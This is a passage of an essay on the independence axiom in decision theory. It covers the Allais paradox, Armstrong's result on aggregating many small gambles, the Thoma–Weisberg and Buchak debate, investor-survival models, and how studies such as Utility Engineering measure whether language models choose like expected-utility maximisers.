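John Broome proposed in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that we treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Felt disappointment probably counts as such a difference, but the colour of the experimenter's tie does not. The objection is that we must then know which preferences are rational before we can apply the axiom. Independence therefore can't settle the dispute with Allais on its own, because the two sides disagree about whether the spread of a gamble is itself a reason to prefer one result to another. Broome accepts that decision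 theory needs judgements about which preferences are rational, but people who wanted the axioms to restrict preferences without any judgement of what people care about will find his rule harder to accept.

In the discussion of *On The Independence Axiom*, one reader suggested removing the disappointment by giving the prizes to a charity and never telling the person choosing the result. Thornley knew of no study that had tried this. Another reader said they would still choose Gambles 1 and 4, though not if the charity already had plenty of money. If many people answered this way, disappointment could not fully explain the Allais pattern.

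A 2003 study by Adam Oliver, described in Buchak's *Replies to Commentators* (2017), provides a little evidence about people's reasons. It used health outcomes instead of money. Fourteen of the 38 participants showed the Allais pattern, and seven of these explained both choices. Two gave reasons that suggested rank-dependent weighting, two seemed to judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point that shifted between the problems, and three combined both kinds of reason. This sample of explanations is tiny, but it suggests that no single redescription will cover everyone who shows the pattern.

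### Many small gambles

Even an agent that keeps its outcomes fixed and violates independence may behave like an expected-utility maximiser when it faces enough gambles. Armstrong (2009) proved a result of this kind in *Expected utility without the independence axiom*. He assumes a utility function, so each gamble has a mean and a standard deviation in units of utility, and replaces independence with two weaker conditions.

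- If a lottery's standard deviation is small enough relative to its positive mean, the agent values the lottery almost as highly as receiving the mean for certain.
- The agent never prefers a lottery with a positive mean to receiving that mean for certain.

Suppose the agent must decide whether to accept each of n independent gambles, each with a mean of at least β > 0 and a standard deviation of at most K. The total then has a mean of at least nβ and a standard deviation of at most K√n. As n grows, the standard deviation becomes small compared with the mean, so the agent values taking all the gambles at almost their total mean. Refusing gambles that made up more than a small share of that mean would leave it worse off. For large n, it must therefore accept gambles that make up nearly all of the total mean.

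The Allais agent satisfies both conditions. It values a lottery at the expected utility of the worse of two draws, which is never above the mean and at most about 0.71 standard deviations below it. Suppose it can bet on fair coins, gaining 2 units of utility on heads and losing 1 on tails.

| Number of independent bets | Total mean | Value to the Allais agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.125 |
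| 3 | 1.5 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 50 | about 41.5 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | about 4,915 |

The agent refuses one bet, or two together, but accepts three together. It values 10,000 bets together at within 2 per cent of their mean. If it judged each bet in isolation, it would refuse them all.

The bets must also be independent. If one coin flip settles all 10,000 bets, the agent has an even chance of gaining 20,000 or losing 10,000, a gamble it values at −2,500. A recession or a war can have a similar effect by making many separate investments fail at once.

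An agent that accepts many small bets can still be risk-averse about a large one. Suppose it has accepted all 10,000 independent bets and can add a coin toss that gains 2,000 or loses 1,000. The toss would raise the mean by 500 but lower the value of the whole package by about 208, so the agent refuses. Armstrong's limit on the standard deviation excludes such cases, because the large bet would account for most of the total spread unless the agent faced many more like it. His result therefore supports using expected utility to predict routine decisions, but not a single decision on which most of an agent's future depends.

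### A whole life as one gamble

The Allais agent might not show the Allais pattern if it considered what the prizes could lead to. Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg made this objection to Buchak's theory in 2017. Money is useful for what it leads to, and nobody knows exactly what that will be. Someone might spend $1M on a house and make a lifelong friend next door, or find lead in the soil. So even the sure million is a gamble over how the person's life will go.

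An expected-utility maximiser can ignore this complication, because replacing any part of a gamble with that part's expected utility doesn't change its choice. An agent that violates independence can't ignore it, because the value of each part depends on the rest of the gamble. Buchak agrees that her theory applies only to fully described outcomes.

According to Buchak, Thoma and Weisberg treated each prize as a bell curve of possible utilities, centred on 0, 1 and 2 for $0, $1M and $5M. We can apply the same idea to the Allais agent. If two independent draws come from the same bell curve with standard deviation σ, the worse one is on average σ/√π, or about 0.56σ, below the centre. For σ = 0.1, the four gambles have these values:

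| Gamble | Value if each prize has a fixed utility | Value if σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9436 |
| 2 | 0.9901 | 0.9448 |
| 3 | 0.0121 | −0.0333 |
| 4 | 0.0200 | −0.0263 |

The agent now chooses Gambles 2 and 4, as an expected-utility maximiser with the same utilities would. Gamble 1 loses more from the added uncertainty than Gamble 2 does because both of its draws always come from the curve for $1M. In Gamble 2, the draws sometimes come from curves for different prizes. The worse draw then almost always comes from the lower prize's curve, so the spread around each prize hardly matters. With these utilities, the Allais pattern disappears once σ exceeds about 0.09.

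Other ways of distorting probabilities do not help much. Thoma and Weisberg considered agents that raise probabilities to some power. At σ = 0.1, the pattern returned only for powers between 2.05 and 2.9, and at σ = 0.2 or more it did not return for any power. They thought any σ below 0.2 was implausibly small. At 0.1, the person would have to believe there was less than one chance in a trillion that life would go no better with the million than without it.

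Buchak replied that the example depends on the shapes of the curves and on the utilities. If $5M is worth only 1.3 times as much as $1M, the pattern is easier to recover. She also thinks a million dollars mainly makes very bad lives less likely, so its curve should peak at a high utility with a long tail of worse results, while the curve for $0 should peak at a low utility with a long tail of better ones. With such curves, an agent that squares probabilities can show the pattern at standard deviations of up to 0.17. The chance that a life with the million has a utility below 0.5 is then about 0.3 per cent, which is small but not absurd.

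She also argued that people who answer Allais's question are not thinking about lead in the soil. In a thought experiment, they are supposed to treat the prizes as goods valued for their own sake, just as someone considering a runaway trolley is not allowed to propose jumping in front of it. The question then shows that it is intelligible to care more about worse results, even if few real choices have the structure Allais described.

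Thoma and Weisberg (2019), in *No escape from Allais*, answered that both replies have technical and philosophical problems. Buchak's appeal to the thought experiment is less helpful than her changes to the curves for predicting what an agent will do, because an agent in the world has to deal with the uncertainty that the thought experiment sets aside. If that uncertainty is large and roughly symmetrical, the agent's choices may look like those of an expected-utility maximiser even though its preferences violate independence.

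### Which investors survive

Steven Byrnes asked whether agents that obey the axiom would gradually gain control of more resources, and economists have studied a version of this question. In *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992), Lawrence Blume and David Easley modelled investors who save the same share of their wealth and bet on uncertain events. Wealth moves towards the investors with the highest expected logarithmic growth rate, so an expected-utility maximiser with correct beliefs can lose wealth to an investor who follows some other rule.

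To see how this applies to independence, suppose investors can bet at even odds on a coin that lands heads 75 per cent of the time. Each investor picks a fixed share of its wealth to stake on heads in each of 100 rounds.

| Investor | Obeys independence? | Share staked | Typical growth per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected logarithm of wealth | Yes | 50% | 14% |
| Maximises median final wealth | No | 50% | 14% |
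| Squares probabilities, logarithmic utility, judges all rounds together | No | about 45% | 13.8% |
| Squares probabilities, logarithmic utility, judges each round alone | No | 12.5% | 5.6% |
| Maximises expected wealth | Yes | 100% | Ruined by the first tails |

The investor that maximises expected wealth obeys the independence axiom, but has only a 0.3 per cent chance of still having money after 20 rounds. The investor that maximises median wealth violates the axiom and does exactly as well as the logarithmic investor. Competition in this example favours a particular way of staking money, which agents can adopt whether or not they obey the axiom.

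Later models allow investors to decide how much to save. Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2000 that when investors are equally patient and can trade on every possible event, those with accurate beliefs survive whatever their attitude to risk. Blume and Easley reached a similar conclusion in 2006, but showed that it can fail when markets do not cover every event. These models compare expected-utility maximisers with one another, so they do not directly test the axiom, but they suggest a danger for some investors that violate it. In the table, the investor that squares probabilities and judges each round alone knows the true odds, yet stakes as much as a logarithmic investor that believes heads has a 56 per cent chance. It may therefore lose out in markets where investors with inaccurate beliefs do.

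Judging the rounds together nearly removes the disadvantage, for the reason Armstrong gave. Logarithmic gains add up over independent rounds, so their spread matters less and less. Competition may therefore favour violators that plan ahead over those that don't, and may make the ones that plan ahead hard to distinguish from expected-utility maximisers.

### Language models choosing between lotteries

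Researchers can also measure how existing AI systems choose. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues showed language models pairs from a set of 500 short descriptions of states of the world and asked which state they would prefer. They asked each question with the options in both orders, then fitted a statistical model that gives each description an average utility and some random variation. Larger language models had more consistent preferences. For the largest, the chance that three randomly chosen options formed a cycle fell below 1 per cent.

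Mazeika and colleagues tested for expected utility by including lotteries among the options. Some lotteries stated the probabilities, and others described an uncertain situation and left the model to judge the odds. They compared the utility fitted to each lottery with the probability-weighted average of the utilities fitted to its outcomes. The gap tended to shrink as models became more capable, which they took as evidence that expected-utility behaviour emerges with scale.

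A small average gap between an agent's valuations and expected utility is weaker evidence for independence than it seems. Consider an agent that raises probabilities to the power 1.2 instead of squaring them, and gives $0, $1M and $5M utilities of 0, 1 and 1.15. It values the four Allais gambles at 1, 0.9975, 0.0707 and 0.0726, so it chooses Gambles 1 and 4, which violates independence. Yet its value for any lottery differs from the expected utility by less than 7 per cent of the utility gap between the best and worst prizes. An experimenter who looked only at average error could easily mistake this for noise. To detect the violation, the experimenter would have to ask about pairs of lotteries that share a component, then change that component while keeping everything else fixed.

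Answers to hypothetical questions also don't show what a system would do in a task with several stages. A language model trained on discussions of the Allais paradox may give the textbook answer, then choose differently when a business decision has the same structure. Mazeika and colleagues asked about single choices, so their results cannot show whether a model with Allais preferences would pay to switch and then pay to switch back, refuse the first offer, or keep to its plan. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by telling a model in advance about every offer in a money pump and then letting it trade.
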